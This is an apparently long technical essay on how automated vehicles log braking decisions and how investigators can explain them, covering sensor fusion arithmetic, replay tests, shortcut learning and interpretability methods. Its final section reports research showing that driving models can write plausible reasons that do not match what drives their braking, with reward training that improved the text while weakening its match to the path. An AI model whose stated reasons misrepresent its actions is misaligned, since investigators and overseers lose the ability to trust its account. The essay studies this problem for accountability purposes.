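The ITU report lists what a developer would have to show after its vehicle hit Molly: whether and when the vehicle observed her and classified her as a pedestrian, how it predicted her movements, and how accurate those predictions were. The developer would also have to identify other objects and risks that might have influenced the vehicle. The worked record has no fields for those other objects and risks. If the planner had avoided braking hard because a lorry was close behind, a log of the pedestrian alone would not explain the decision.

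The group's data format requires less. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022) requires the entry for an object to contain its position and the time of measurement. The object's class is optional, as are the confidence and sensor fields that the format takes from ETSI. A vehicle could therefore follow the format without recording whether it had recognised Molly as a human. These fields may be optional because the format is meant to monitor driving behaviour across many designs while protecting intellectual property.

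Omeiza and colleagues go further in their survey of explanations for automated driving. They apply the Molly Problem to each stage and want authorised people to have access to the sensor types and data transformations behind the vehicle's representation of Molly, and to the detection and tracking confidence. For the planner, they add the alternative plans it evaluated, the risk it assigned to each, and the uncertainty threshold at which it acted. They come closest to asking for the fusion method when they ask for the sensor types and transformations, but the confidence scores are of little use without that method.

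### Confidence from each sensor

Separate scores show which sensors picked up the pedestrian and how strongly. If the vehicle had hit a pedestrian in plain view and the lidar score was 0.05, an investigator would start with the lidar and its detector. A single combined score would not show which sensor to examine first. According to the 2021 ITU report, if a sensor seems to be at fault, the vehicle manufacturer should establish whether the sensor malfunctioned or the manufacturer used it wrongly. If the sensor malfunctioned, its supplier should look for the cause.

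A confidence score does not show why it is high or low, or how much it affected the decision to brake. A radar score of 0.35, for example, could come from a weak echo, a parked car next to the pedestrian, or a detector trained on few examples of people standing still.

A log also has to distinguish a low score from a missing one. The radar might report 0.35 because it detected only weak signs of a pedestrian, or it might report nothing because a lorry blocked its view. The software may treat a low score as evidence against a pedestrian and ignore a missing one. If the log records a missing score as zero, the reader will think the sensor reported a clear road with full confidence.

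### The fusion method

One common way to combine the scores is to convert each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and add the logarithms of the odds. For the worked record:

camera: ln(0.62 ÷ 0.38) = 0.49

radar: ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = −0.62

lidar: ln(0.91 ÷ 0.09) = 2.31

The sum is 2.18, which converts back to a probability:

fused probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2.18) ≈ 0.90

The fused confidence of 0.90 is above the threshold of 0.85, and the TTC of 2.4 s is below 2.5 s, so the vehicle brakes. The calculation treats each score as a true probability and assumes that, before any sensor reported, a pedestrian was as likely to be there as not (an even prior). It also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If fog affects the camera and the lidar together, 0.90 may be too high.

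Software that takes the plain average of the same three scores gets 0.63 and does not brake. Braking would be a malfunction in that software, whereas failing to brake would be a malfunction in software that adds log-odds. An investigator who has the scores but not the fusion method therefore cannot explain the decision or tell which behaviour would be a malfunction.

The method also determines how much each score contributed, which is hard to guess from the scores alone. With log-odds, the lidar's 0.91 would pass the 0.85 threshold on its own. Adding the radar lowers the result to 0.845, just below the threshold. Adding the camera raises it to 0.90, so the camera made the difference even though its score was only 0.62. This arithmetic can be done by hand, but in a real system, finding out whether a score mattered may require tests with changed inputs.

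### Early, late and learned fusion

The worked record assumes late fusion, in which each sensor has its own detector and the software combines their results. This design is the most convenient to log because it already produces a separate score for each sensor. But each detector may discard faint evidence before the software can combine it. The system could then miss a pedestrian whom all three sensors pick up weakly, even though the combined signals would have been strong enough for a detection.

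Early fusion combines the sensor data before detection. For example, the software can project the lidar's points onto the camera image to give parts of the image a distance, then run one detector on the result. That detector might give the pedestrian a score of 0.93, but there are no separate camera and lidar scores to record. A log can still store the raw data from both sensors, the time of each measurement and the alignment between the sensors. The alignment matters because a small error could assign the pedestrian's distance to the wall behind them.

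With learned fusion, training determines how the system combines the data. In a simple version of late fusion, training might set weights of 0.4 for the camera's log-odds, 0.2 for the radar's and 0.6 for the lidar's. With these weights, the result for the worked record is about 0.81, and the vehicle does not brake. A reader can follow this calculation if the log contains the weights or a software version that can be used to look them up.

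More often, a network turns each sensor's data into large arrays of numbers and combines them in further layers before detecting any objects. It then produces one joint score, as Autoware's camera and lidar detector does. Each sensor's influence can change with the scene, so the network may depend more on the lidar at night than by day. No number inside the network necessarily represents the camera's confidence that an object is a pedestrian.

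An accurate log for this kind of system would leave the individual scores blank and record the joint score, the network's version, and which sensors supplied data and when. A reader could then see, for example, that the camera image was half a second old, but not how much difference that made.

### The class label

The class label shows how the system classified the object, and therefore which rules applied to it. If the braking rule covers only pedestrians and the label was "other", that is a reason the vehicle did not brake. The label can't show why the detector assigned it. If the system brakes for any solid object in the lane, the label may not have affected the decision.

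A stored class label can also hide uncertainty about the classification. A detector that gives pedestrian 0.40, cyclist 0.35 and other 0.25 produces the same label as one that gives pedestrian 0.95. It is better to store all the class probabilities, separately from the probability that an object is there at all. Suppose the probability that an object is in the lane is 0.9 and, if one is there, the probability that it is a pedestrian is 0.6. The probability that a pedestrian is in the lane is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A rule that brakes only when this probability reaches 0.85 would not brake, despite the 0.9 probability that something is in the lane.

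### Time-to-collision

The stored TTC shows how urgent the situation was according to the software. A series of TTC values also gives the time at which the software identified the risk, which the Molly survey asked about. An outsider can check each value against the distance and speed, but only with the formula. If the vehicle in the worked record is already slowing by 1 m/s² because the software has cut the power, a formula that takes this into account gives

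36 = 15t − 0.5t², so t ≈ 2.6 s

The simple formula still gives 2.4 s. Only one of the two results satisfies the rule, although both come from the same sensor measurements.

An empty TTC field can be ambiguous too. If Molly is standing on the pavement and the software predicts that she will stay there, there is no predicted collision and so no TTC. The field would also be empty if the software had failed to detect her. A reader needs her predicted path to tell a wrong forecast from a missed detection.

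The TTC also cannot show whether the planner acted on it or on another measure, such as required deceleration.

### The decision threshold

A reader can tell how close the decision was by comparing the fused probability with the threshold. If the log gives a fused probability of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.85, instead of the worked record's "yes", the reader can see that a threshold of 0.92 would have prevented the braking. The log should contain the threshold in force at that moment, because a developer may let it vary with speed or weather.

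A yes-or-no field can mislead readers who don't know its threshold. The 2022 ITU format includes an indicator of whether the distance to another road user is safe. The indicator is true unless the system is at least 90% confident that the distance is too short in all three directions. If the system is 80% confident that a pedestrian is dangerously close, the log records "safe". Someone who knows the definition will read this as "not shown to be unsafe", but a jury might take it literally.

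Knowing that the threshold was 0.85 does not show whether it was a reasonable choice. A lower value would make the vehicle brake for more real pedestrians, but also for more shadows and plastic bags. To judge the choice, an investigator needs the company's test results and its reasons for accepting a certain number of errors.

### The software version

The version number links a log entry to the fusion method, weights, formulas and thresholds that applied. It needs the least storage of these fields and is probably the most useful, but the object entry in the ITU format has no field for it.

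A software version number such as "5.2.1" helps explain a braking decision only if the company keeps that version and lets the investigator examine it or an accurate description of it. Two vehicles with the same version may have different settings files, maps or sensor alignments, so the log needs to identify those too.

### When the stored values are the reason

These fields show why the vehicle braked if the stored values are the ones the braking rule used, the reader knows the rule and its version, and the record includes the object's earlier history.

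Even if every number in a log is correct, the log may not contain the inputs the planner actually used. The software may run on several computers at once, and *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) warns that it is very hard to log all events correctly in fast, distributed systems. In the worked example, the TTC was 2.5 s at one update and 2.4 s at the next. If the log pairs the earlier TTC with the later command, the vehicle appears to have braked against its own rule. The surest remedy is for the planner to record the values it has just used, instead of having a separate program collect them from the other stages.

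Even when a logged value sounds like an explanation, a reader needs to know the software's decision rule to tell whether it is one. Gadd, De Martini and colleagues (2020), in *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)*, imagine a vehicle in heavy rain that switches from camera to radar to work out its position. Its explanation for a developer or auditor is that the camera's performance dropped by 5%. This is the reason if the software has a rule to switch after a drop of that size. If a rain sensor triggered the switch instead, the drop was real but did not cause it.

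The history matters because a tracker usually carries its earlier estimate forward. The even prior in the fusion calculation suits an object that the system has only just noticed. Suppose earlier detections had left the tracker with a probability of 0.30 that a pedestrian was there. The prior odds are then 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43, and the three new scores multiply them by 8.9. This gives odds of 3.8, or a probability of about 0.79, and the vehicle does not brake. Someone who had only the latest scores, the log-odds method and the threshold would have calculated 0.90 and concluded that the braking had failed.

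If the log contains all of this, an outsider can repeat the calculation and get the same command as the vehicle. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that an ethical black box would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot had made an incorrect decision. The claim is about robots with an ethical governor, a component that reasons about ethics, and it assumes that the box stores the sequence of internal states in that reasoning. It is also plausible for an explicit braking rule, but only for the steps the rule covers. The record would show that the vehicle braked because 0.90 was above 0.85 and 2.4 s was below 2.5 s, but not why the camera detector gave the pedestrian 0.62. If the planner is a trained network, there may be no such rule for the outsider to apply, even if the log contains every input.

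## The case for rerunning the decision instead of reading the log

A complete and correct log can still mix the values that led to the braking with values that had no effect on it. If the planner brakes for any solid object in its lane, for example, the label "pedestrian" makes no difference, but it still appears in the log every time the vehicle brakes for a person. An investigator who changed the label to "other" and reran the software would see the vehicle brake anyway, and could rule out the label as an explanation.

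A replay runs the same software version again on the recorded inputs. A counterfactual test is a replay with one factor changed, and the factor mattered if the command changes as a result.

### Taking one sensor away

In the worked record, the TTC satisfies its half of the braking rule throughout, so the command depends on whether the fused probability reaches 0.85. Rerunning only the log-odds fusion, with some sensors left out, gives these results:

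| Sensors left out | Fused probability | Does the vehicle brake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | Yes |
| Radar | 0.94 | Yes |
| Camera | 0.845 | No, by a narrow margin |
| Lidar | 0.47 | No |
| Camera and radar | 0.91 | Yes |

The camera and the lidar were each necessary, since the vehicle drives on if either is missing, which the raw scores do not show.

In the last row, the radar is gone too and the lidar is enough by itself, so the camera was necessary only because the radar score was low. Removing one sensor at a time can also miss a cause. A vehicle with two lidars that both score 0.91 would brake with either one, so two single removals would suggest that neither lidar mattered. An investigator therefore has to try combinations, and their number grows from seven for three sensors to more than a million for 20 factors.

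A replay can also show how far a score could have moved without changing the command. The camera score could have fallen from 0.62 to about 0.51, but the lidar score only from 0.91 to about 0.87.

These results depend on what "leaving out" a sensor means. In the table, the missing sensor adds nothing to the sum, which is equivalent to a score of 0.5. If the software instead replaced the missing radar score with 0.01, the fused probability would drop to 0.14 and the vehicle would not brake. The radar would then look essential to the decision to brake, even though its actual reading had worked against braking.

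A reader of a good log could do these calculations by hand. Rerunning the software also lets an investigator test changes to the camera image, whose effects can't be calculated from the logged scores. For example, the investigator could paint out a parked car behind the pedestrian, run the camera detector on the edited image and see whether the score of 0.62 rises.

### What the vehicle would have to store

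A replay starts from the raw inputs: the sensor data as the software received it, the vehicle's own speed, the map and the alignment of the sensors. Even small losses in this data can change the result. If the recorder thins out the lidar points to save space, the detector might score the thinned copy at 0.86 instead of 0.91. The fused probability would then be about 0.84 and the replayed vehicle would not brake, so the investigator would be looking for a fault that the recorder had created.

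Rerunning the decision also requires the program, its settings and the model weights, which are the numbers that training set in each network. Somebody has to keep these files, perhaps for years after the company has updated every car on the road.

The software also carries information over from earlier moments, such as the tracker's previous estimate of whether a pedestrian is there. The recorder can save this internal state directly, or the replay can start a few seconds early and let the software rebuild it. At ten updates a second, starting five seconds early means running 50 updates before the braking decision, and that may be too few if the software keeps information for longer.

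Timing is harder to restore. In the vehicle, the stages run in parallel, and a camera image that arrives slightly late may miss the update it was meant for. An office computer that reads the images from a file could deliver all of them on time, so the replay would use an image that the vehicle did not yet have, taken 1.5 m closer to the pedestrian. To avoid this, the replay has to deliver each message with the same delay it had in the vehicle.

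Finally, the rerun has to do the arithmetic in the same way as the original run. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A different chip may use a different order. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change the command when a value is close to a threshold. If the car brakes at 0.85 or above, a rerun that produces 0.8499999 instead of the original 0.8500001 will not brake.

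Learned planners can be sensitive to order on a much larger scale. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) reordered the list of surrounding objects given to the planner PlanT 2.0, without changing the objects themselves. At the 99th percentile, the planned speed changed by 2.0 m/s and the planned path by 1.5 m. A replay that restored the right objects in the wrong order could therefore produce a noticeably different plan.

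The investigator should first replay the decision with nothing changed. If that replay does not reproduce the original braking, the investigator can't attribute a different command in a later run to whatever changed in that run. Some planners draw random numbers, so replaying them requires either the original random seed or many runs. If such a planner brakes in 90 of 100 unchanged runs and in 12 of 100 runs without the pedestrian, the pedestrian clearly affected the decision, although no single run would prove it.

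### Removing a sensor can create a scene the model has never met

Dropping the camera's term from a sum cleanly removes its contribution. A network that fuses camera and lidar data internally has no such term, and the obvious substitute is to feed it a black image. But because the network was trained on pictures of streets, it may be responding to the strangeness of the black image, in which case the test does not measure what the camera contributed to the original decision.

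Medical imaging has the same difficulty. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of explanations for breast MRI models, reviews evidence that replacing parts of an image with a fixed value can distort the results of such tests. Researchers responded by using replacements that look more like normal data. For transformer-based image models, the study recommends blocking the model's access to a region instead of replacing its pixels.

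When rerunning a driving decision, it is often better to remove an object from the scene than to remove a sensor's data, because a street without a pedestrian is an ordinary input. But if the edit removes the pedestrian from the camera image and leaves the lidar points or a shadow on the road, the network receives contradictory input that may never have appeared in its training data. Simulators avoid this by rendering the same street with and without the pedestrian.

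### When the rerun takes a different course

Changing a command also changes what happens next. Suppose the vehicle in the worked record braked at the required 3.1 m/s², and a replay without the camera does not brake. The replayed vehicle would be about 1.6 m ahead of the real one after one second and about 6 m ahead after two. The stored images were taken from the real vehicle's positions, so once the two vehicles' positions differ, the images show the street from the wrong place for the replayed vehicle.

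If the car behaves differently in the rerun, somebody also has to simulate how the people around it would have responded, because the recording contains only their responses to the real vehicle. The pedestrian may have stood still because the car was visibly slowing, and a driver behind may have braked because the car did.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe simulating the behaviour of others and generating realistic new sensor data as open problems. They distinguish open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recorded drive, from closed-loop tests, in which the planner controls the vehicle and the scene responds.

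A replay is therefore most reliable for determining whether the software would have issued a particular command at a particular moment if one thing had been different. The recorded inputs remain valid only until the first changed command, so any conclusion about whether the vehicle would then have hit someone depends on the simulation.

AEB suits the narrow question well, because each event centres on a single command. The British research project MOVE_UK re-simulated AEB events recorded in real driving. With such a recording, an engineer can run a new software version on the seconds before an unnecessary braking and see whether it still brakes. If it doesn't, the recording can't show what would have happened next.

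### Planners that made little use of their cameras

For an end-to-end model, replay may be the only way to connect the displayed detections with the plan. Li and colleagues gave an example with planners tested on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. Each planner was scored by the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's, measured one, two and three seconds ahead.

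Researchers built a small network called Ego-MLP that had no camera input and received only the vehicle's speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a driving command. They compared it with VAD, an end-to-end planner that uses cameras and the vehicle's own motion, and then disturbed VAD's inputs.

| Planner and input | Average distance from the driver's path | Object detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
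| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | none |
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 m | 45.5 |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.0 |
| VAD, normal images, speed input halved | 3.19 m | 45.5 |
| Driving straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | none |

With blank images, VAD's detection failed completely, but its plan got only 9 cm worse. With the speed input halved, detection was as good as before, but the plan was off by more than 3 m. On this test, most of the planned path did not depend on the detections, though someone who read the two side by side would naturally assume that it did.

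The 3.19 m in the bottom half of the table is not a fault by itself, because a planner that used speed properly would also plan a shorter path if its speed input were halved. The result with blank images is more informative, although such images too are unlike anything in normal driving.

The data set also made the shortcut easy, because the car is driving straight in 73.9% of nuScenes and continuing as before is usually right. Li and colleagues answered the question in their title with "yes and no". Ego-MLP's planned paths crossed the edge of the road more often than VAD's, at 2.93% against 2.47%. In tests of their own planner, map information made the paths worse on straight roads but reduced collisions in turns. Their results are averages over mostly uneventful driving, so they do not establish that VAD would ignore a pedestrian.

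### Causal confusion

Imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy a human driver, can produce this kind of shortcut by itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the recorded driver's braking almost perfectly, but it fails on the road because the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

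A log from such a model would look convincing, but it would list both a pedestrian ahead and a lit lamp each time the model braked, without showing which of them the model had used. Rerunning the model with the lamp switched off in the input would show this.

Their driving evidence came from an earlier study by other researchers, which used a near-photorealistic video game. The study compared two models of the same design, only one of which also received the car's past positions. That model predicted held-out driving better, with an error of 0.834 against 0.989 for the other model. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other model did, and it averaged 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Results varied widely around these averages.

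De Haan and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately by printing the player's previous action on the screen in the video game Pong. The model trained with this addition predicted the demonstrations better but played worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later treated this form of the problem, in which a model repeats its previous action, as common enough to need its own remedy.

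To remedy this, de Haan and colleagues built a counterfactual test into training. They trained one network that could run with any part of its input switched off, tried different combinations of inputs in the game, and kept those that scored best. In Pong, the resulting model performed as well as one that had never seen the printed action. They did not show that the method works for driving, where it is much harder to split a camera image into separate factors and switch them off.

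### The shortcut in newer models

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a far more capable system, for the same weakness. It takes in camera images and the vehicle's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They rendered pairs of street scenes in a simulator, identical except that one contained a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

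The model had detected the obstacle. A simple classifier that read the network's internal values distinguished obstacle scenes from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998. This means it would rank a random obstacle scene above a random empty one 99.8% of the time.

To find out what the plan depended on instead, they took 120 real driving clips and removed one input at a time. Removing the vehicle's motion history shifted the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. For steering, the cameras mattered considerably more. Deleting the motion history also creates an unusual input, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. But in unaltered scenes, too, the planned distance followed the vehicle's speed far more closely than it followed the distance to the object ahead.

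The failure persisted when the model was in control. In 24 reconstructed scenes, the researchers placed a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead and let the model keep replanning as it approached. Frontal collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, though a deceleration of 1.4 m/s² or less at the relevant moments would have been enough to avoid them. In a stricter test, the researchers made a car already in the recording stop. Among 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid that car, it slowed somewhat but still hit the car in 13, compared with none when the car drove on.

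They then added a term to the planning step that penalised paths through the obstacle, without changing the model's weights. With exact information about the obstacle's position, the share of paths that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The planner could therefore produce a stop, and the fault was that the visual information influenced it too weakly. An investigator with only a log of detected objects would have seen a correct entry for the obstacle and probably started looking in the wrong place.

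This is one model, and most of the obstacles were simulated. In ordinary recorded driving, mostly past cars parked at the kerb, only 2.5% of its plans touched an object. That difference suggests that testing on everyday recordings can miss the weakness, because human drivers rarely get into the situations where it appears.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can show a similar dependence. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), models given a false value for the car's own speed scored below a chance-based reference on questions about its current and future speed.

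Designers have tried to remove the shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a planner with separate branches for the scene and the vehicle's own motion, and reports that it relies much less on the vehicle's motion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) uses the model's perception to guide its training, so that it depends less on copying a human path. The paper reports that the model completed 48.64% of its tasks in closed-loop tests, well ahead of earlier methods. *VLGA* (2026) compares the planner's results using the true speed with its results using the model's own estimate, keeping the weights the same.

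Better driving scores, however, don't show that a model reasons causally. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls shortcut learning an open challenge and points out that standard driving metrics can't distinguish causal reasoning from a shortcut that scores well. An investigator would still have to change the input and see whether the plan changes.

### Looking inside the network

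Researchers also examine the network itself, and some of their methods establish much more than others.

A saliency map colours the parts of an image according to their estimated influence on the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates how strongly the output would respond to small changes in one of the network's layers and projects the result onto the image. If the map for the worked record highlighted the pedestrian, that would suggest the pedestrian had influenced the decision. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites experiments in which some saliency methods hardly reacted to changes in the model's parameters, and other experiments in which several methods ranked pixels about as well as chance.

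A map is more useful for choosing what to test. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver assistance systems, blurs or covers the pixels that Grad-CAM highlights most, then runs the system again. It can do the same to an equal number of random pixels. If altering the random pixels changes the driving just as much, the map was a poor explanation.

Attention weights are easy to misread in a similar way. These numbers inside a transformer determine how strongly it mixes information from one part of the input into another, and researchers often display them as a measure of which parts mattered. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) shows a raw attention map that marked flower beds and a distant traffic sign as significant.

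Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared attention weights with the results of rerunning the planner without each object, using more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed or path by more than reordering the list of objects could explain. Attention worked reasonably well on straight single-lane roads and less well at intersections and on roads with several lanes. None of the three ways of combining the weights found every relevant object, and settings that found more of them also flagged more irrelevant ones. The removal test can also miss relevant objects, because it would count an object as irrelevant if it lowered the planned speed by 1.9 m/s without changing the path.

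A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact, such as the presence of a pedestrian, from a network's internal values. The classifier that found Alpamayo's obstacles was a probe. If a probe succeeds, the internal values contain information about that fact. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a useful control by training a second probe on the raw input. If the fact can be read easily from the input, the first probe's success is little evidence of what the network has worked out. A probe can also be useful without explaining anything. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one to warn that a driving model is about to fail.

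A probe cannot establish that the network uses the information, as Alpamayo's collisions show. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), a study of networks that plan delivery routes, therefore follows probing with activation patching. The researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. To test a recorded braking decision, the researcher could copy values from a matched scene without the pedestrian into the original run. If the brake command disappears, the network was using the values that were replaced.

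Exact tests of this kind take a lot of computation in a large network. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) first estimates the influence of every internal feature with a quick approximation. It then runs the exact test on the strongest candidates by setting each to its average value over the data set.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to break the internal values of a simple single-camera planner into separate features. Adjusting individual features changed braking and the curve of the path in a predictable way. This is good evidence that those features can control braking, but it does not show that one of them caused a particular braking on the road, where it may have been inactive. To show that, an investigator has to change the feature in a replay of the event. Even then, an extreme setting can push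 the network into a state that no real scene would produce, which is the same problem as with black images, but inside the network rather than at its input.

### Who can run the replay

Defenders of factor logs reply that a replay needs the manufacturer's software, often its special hardware, and engineers who know how to run both. The company may refuse to help, or it may have deleted that version of the software or gone out of business. If it runs the tests itself, it also has some influence over which changes are tested. In the worked record, removing only the radar would make the system look more robust than it was.

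A log in a published format has none of these problems, and an investigator can read it on the day of the crash. Omeiza and colleagues describe a vehicle's recorded observations as clues to the causes of an accident, which is a modest and reasonable claim. Clues can be enough for some work, such as finding false braking by city buses. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, set out an offline procedure that does this by applying fixed criteria and a time-to-collision (TTC) check to recorded data.

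This reply is strongest for modular systems with an explicit braking rule, but it is weak for a model like Alpamayo, whose log could contain a correct entry for the obstacle the car was about to hit.

A regulator could also improve access by requiring manufacturers to deposit every released version of their software with an independent laboratory, which would rerun the decision with the changes investigators chose. The vehicle could store a digital fingerprint of its software and settings to let the laboratory confirm it had the right files. This would cost money, and companies would worry about their secrets, but investigators would no longer have to rely on a manufacturer's goodwill after a crash.

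Even then, the laboratory would need something to compare its replay with. A matching brake command is weak evidence that the laboratory is running the same software version as the vehicle did, because many versions would brake for a person standing 36 m ahead. If the rerun also produces 0.62, 0.35 and 0.91, the values the vehicle logged, the investigator has much stronger evidence.

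## The case for having the driving model state its reasons

An end-to-end model may have no readable values to log, so some developers train it to write a short reason whenever it plans a path. The vehicle could store that text next to the command. For the situation in the worked record, the model might write "Stop for the pedestrian standing in our lane, 36 m ahead."

A sentence like this takes up less than 100 bytes, and a police officer could read it at the roadside without knowing anything about sensor fusion. Recording reasons this way also suits designs that have no explicit braking rule. But a network can learn to write plausible reasons for braking that have nothing to do with why it brakes.

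### From commentary to a reason written before the path

An early example is *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) by Kim and colleagues. Their data set, BDD-X, contains a small number of explanations that people wrote for drivers' behaviour, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA. LINGO-2, from the British company Wayve, can output commentary as well as a planned path, as Yu, Feng and Elbaum note in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). LINGO-2 and NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in images and text and output text and actions. The Alpamayo models write a reason first and then plan the path.

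The text can influence the braking only if the system writes it before choosing the path. Text written afterward can still be a faithful explanation if it correctly identifies what produced the braking. To test this, an investigator has to change the scene, for example by removing the pedestrian, a parked car and a shadow one at a time, and rerun the system after each change. The text passes if it mentions the things whose removal changes the braking and leaves out the rest.

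Some models generate the text and the path side by side from the same internal values. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, points out that the path in such a design does not explicitly depend on the text. Here too, editing the text does not change the path, so the investigator has to change the scene to test whether the explanation is faithful. The edits must be precise, because the text might respond to the pedestrian while the path responds to the pedestrian's shadow. Removing both at once would change the text and the path, and the explanation would wrongly appear faithful.

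When a model writes the text first and passes it to its path planner, an investigator can edit the text and keep the images the same. If the investigator changes "Stop for the pedestrian" to "Continue, the lane is clear" and the vehicle still stops, the sentence did not determine the stop. The investigator also has to change the scene, because a path can depend on a false sentence. If the model wrote "pedestrian" about a litter bin and braked because of that word, the sentence would correctly explain the braking even though there was no pedestrian.

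### How NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA found many existing explanations too vague to train on, such as advice to be cautious. Others mentioned events after the decision, because their writers had seen the whole clip. For Alpamayo-R1, annotators first watched only the two seconds before a decision and noted what might matter. For braking, the decision point was usually half a second before the vehicle began to slow. They then watched the next six seconds and picked the vehicle's first decision from a fixed list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions. Finally, they explained the decision using the factors they had already noted, plus any routing or traffic rules that applied.

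The resulting data set has 700,000 video segments. Humans verified the labels for roughly a tenth of them, and models such as GPT-5 labeled the rest by a similar procedure. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade a sample of 2,000 with true-or-false questions, and its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time. The new labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form explanations. Using GPT-5 both to write and to grade labels is a weakness, though the comparison with human grades reduces it.

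Even a careful label is an observer's inference about someone else's driving. If a driver slowed because a ball had rolled into the road but the annotator noticed only a parked van, the label would train the model to write "van", and nobody could correct the mistake by asking the driver.

When Alpamayo-R1 drives, it writes about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of text, and a separate decoder then plans the path as a series of 64 positions. The decoder receives the network's internal values for the camera images, the vehicle's past motion and the text. It can therefore use the text, but it can also plan from the images and motion alone.

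NVIDIA measured consistency with simple rule-based software, which converted each planned path into basic manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. The score was 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise, including when the software could not interpret the text. "Stop for the pedestrian" would score 1 with any path that stopped in the lane, even if a shadow had triggered the braking.

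The company then used this score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Another reward came from a separate model that graded each reason from 0 to 5 for how well it agreed with the label. These are the results for a small version of Alpamayo-R1:

| Training | Grade for the reason | Consistency with the path | Average distance from the recorded path |
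| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for good reasons and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

The second row should worry anyone who plans to log these sentences, because rewarding the model only for good reasons improved the text but made it match the path less well. The rise to 0.85 is real progress, but it was measured with the same rules used to reward the model in training, so it may overstate how well text and path agree by other standards.

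Training with reasons also improved the driving. On difficult cases, the best of six planned paths was on average 0.868 m from the recorded one, against 0.994 m for a model without reasons. In 75 simulated scenarios, the vehicle left the road in 11%, down from 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a change within the margin of error. Writing the reasons took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each plan, and the vehicle in the worked record would travel about 1 m in that time.

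None of this requires the text to be faithful. Learning to write reasons could improve how the network represents the street, even if the path it plans doesn't depend on the reasons it writes.

### Editing the text

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a driving model's planned path depends on the reasoning it states. They edited the text of four models and had each model plan again from the same images. They left out a fifth, OmniDrive, because its planner does not receive the text.

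Any edit might disturb a network a little, even one that keeps the meaning. They therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = change in the path after the edit − change in the path after a paraphrase

For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives average results for three of the models on one set of 349 real driving events. The last column shows how often the path ended on the left or right when the unedited text had announced a move to that side.

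| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on the presence of some text than on the text's content. Replacing the words with a string of dots also had more effect than rewriting the decision. For the fourth model, ORION, which was tested on other scenes, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

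Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to the meaning of its text, but the strongest edit had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Although a wrong sentence could pull the path off course, deleting the text moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. The model seems to have planned much the same path without the text, probably because the decoder also got that information from the images and the vehicle's motion.

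A larger effect may not be better. If someone changes "Stop for the pedestrian" to "Continue, the lane is clear" while the pedestrian is in full view, a safety engineer would want the vehicle to stop anyway, but an investigator would want it to drive on, because only then would the sentence have determined the path. A model that also plans directly from its cameras may therefore be safer, but its stated reason is weaker evidence of why it braked.

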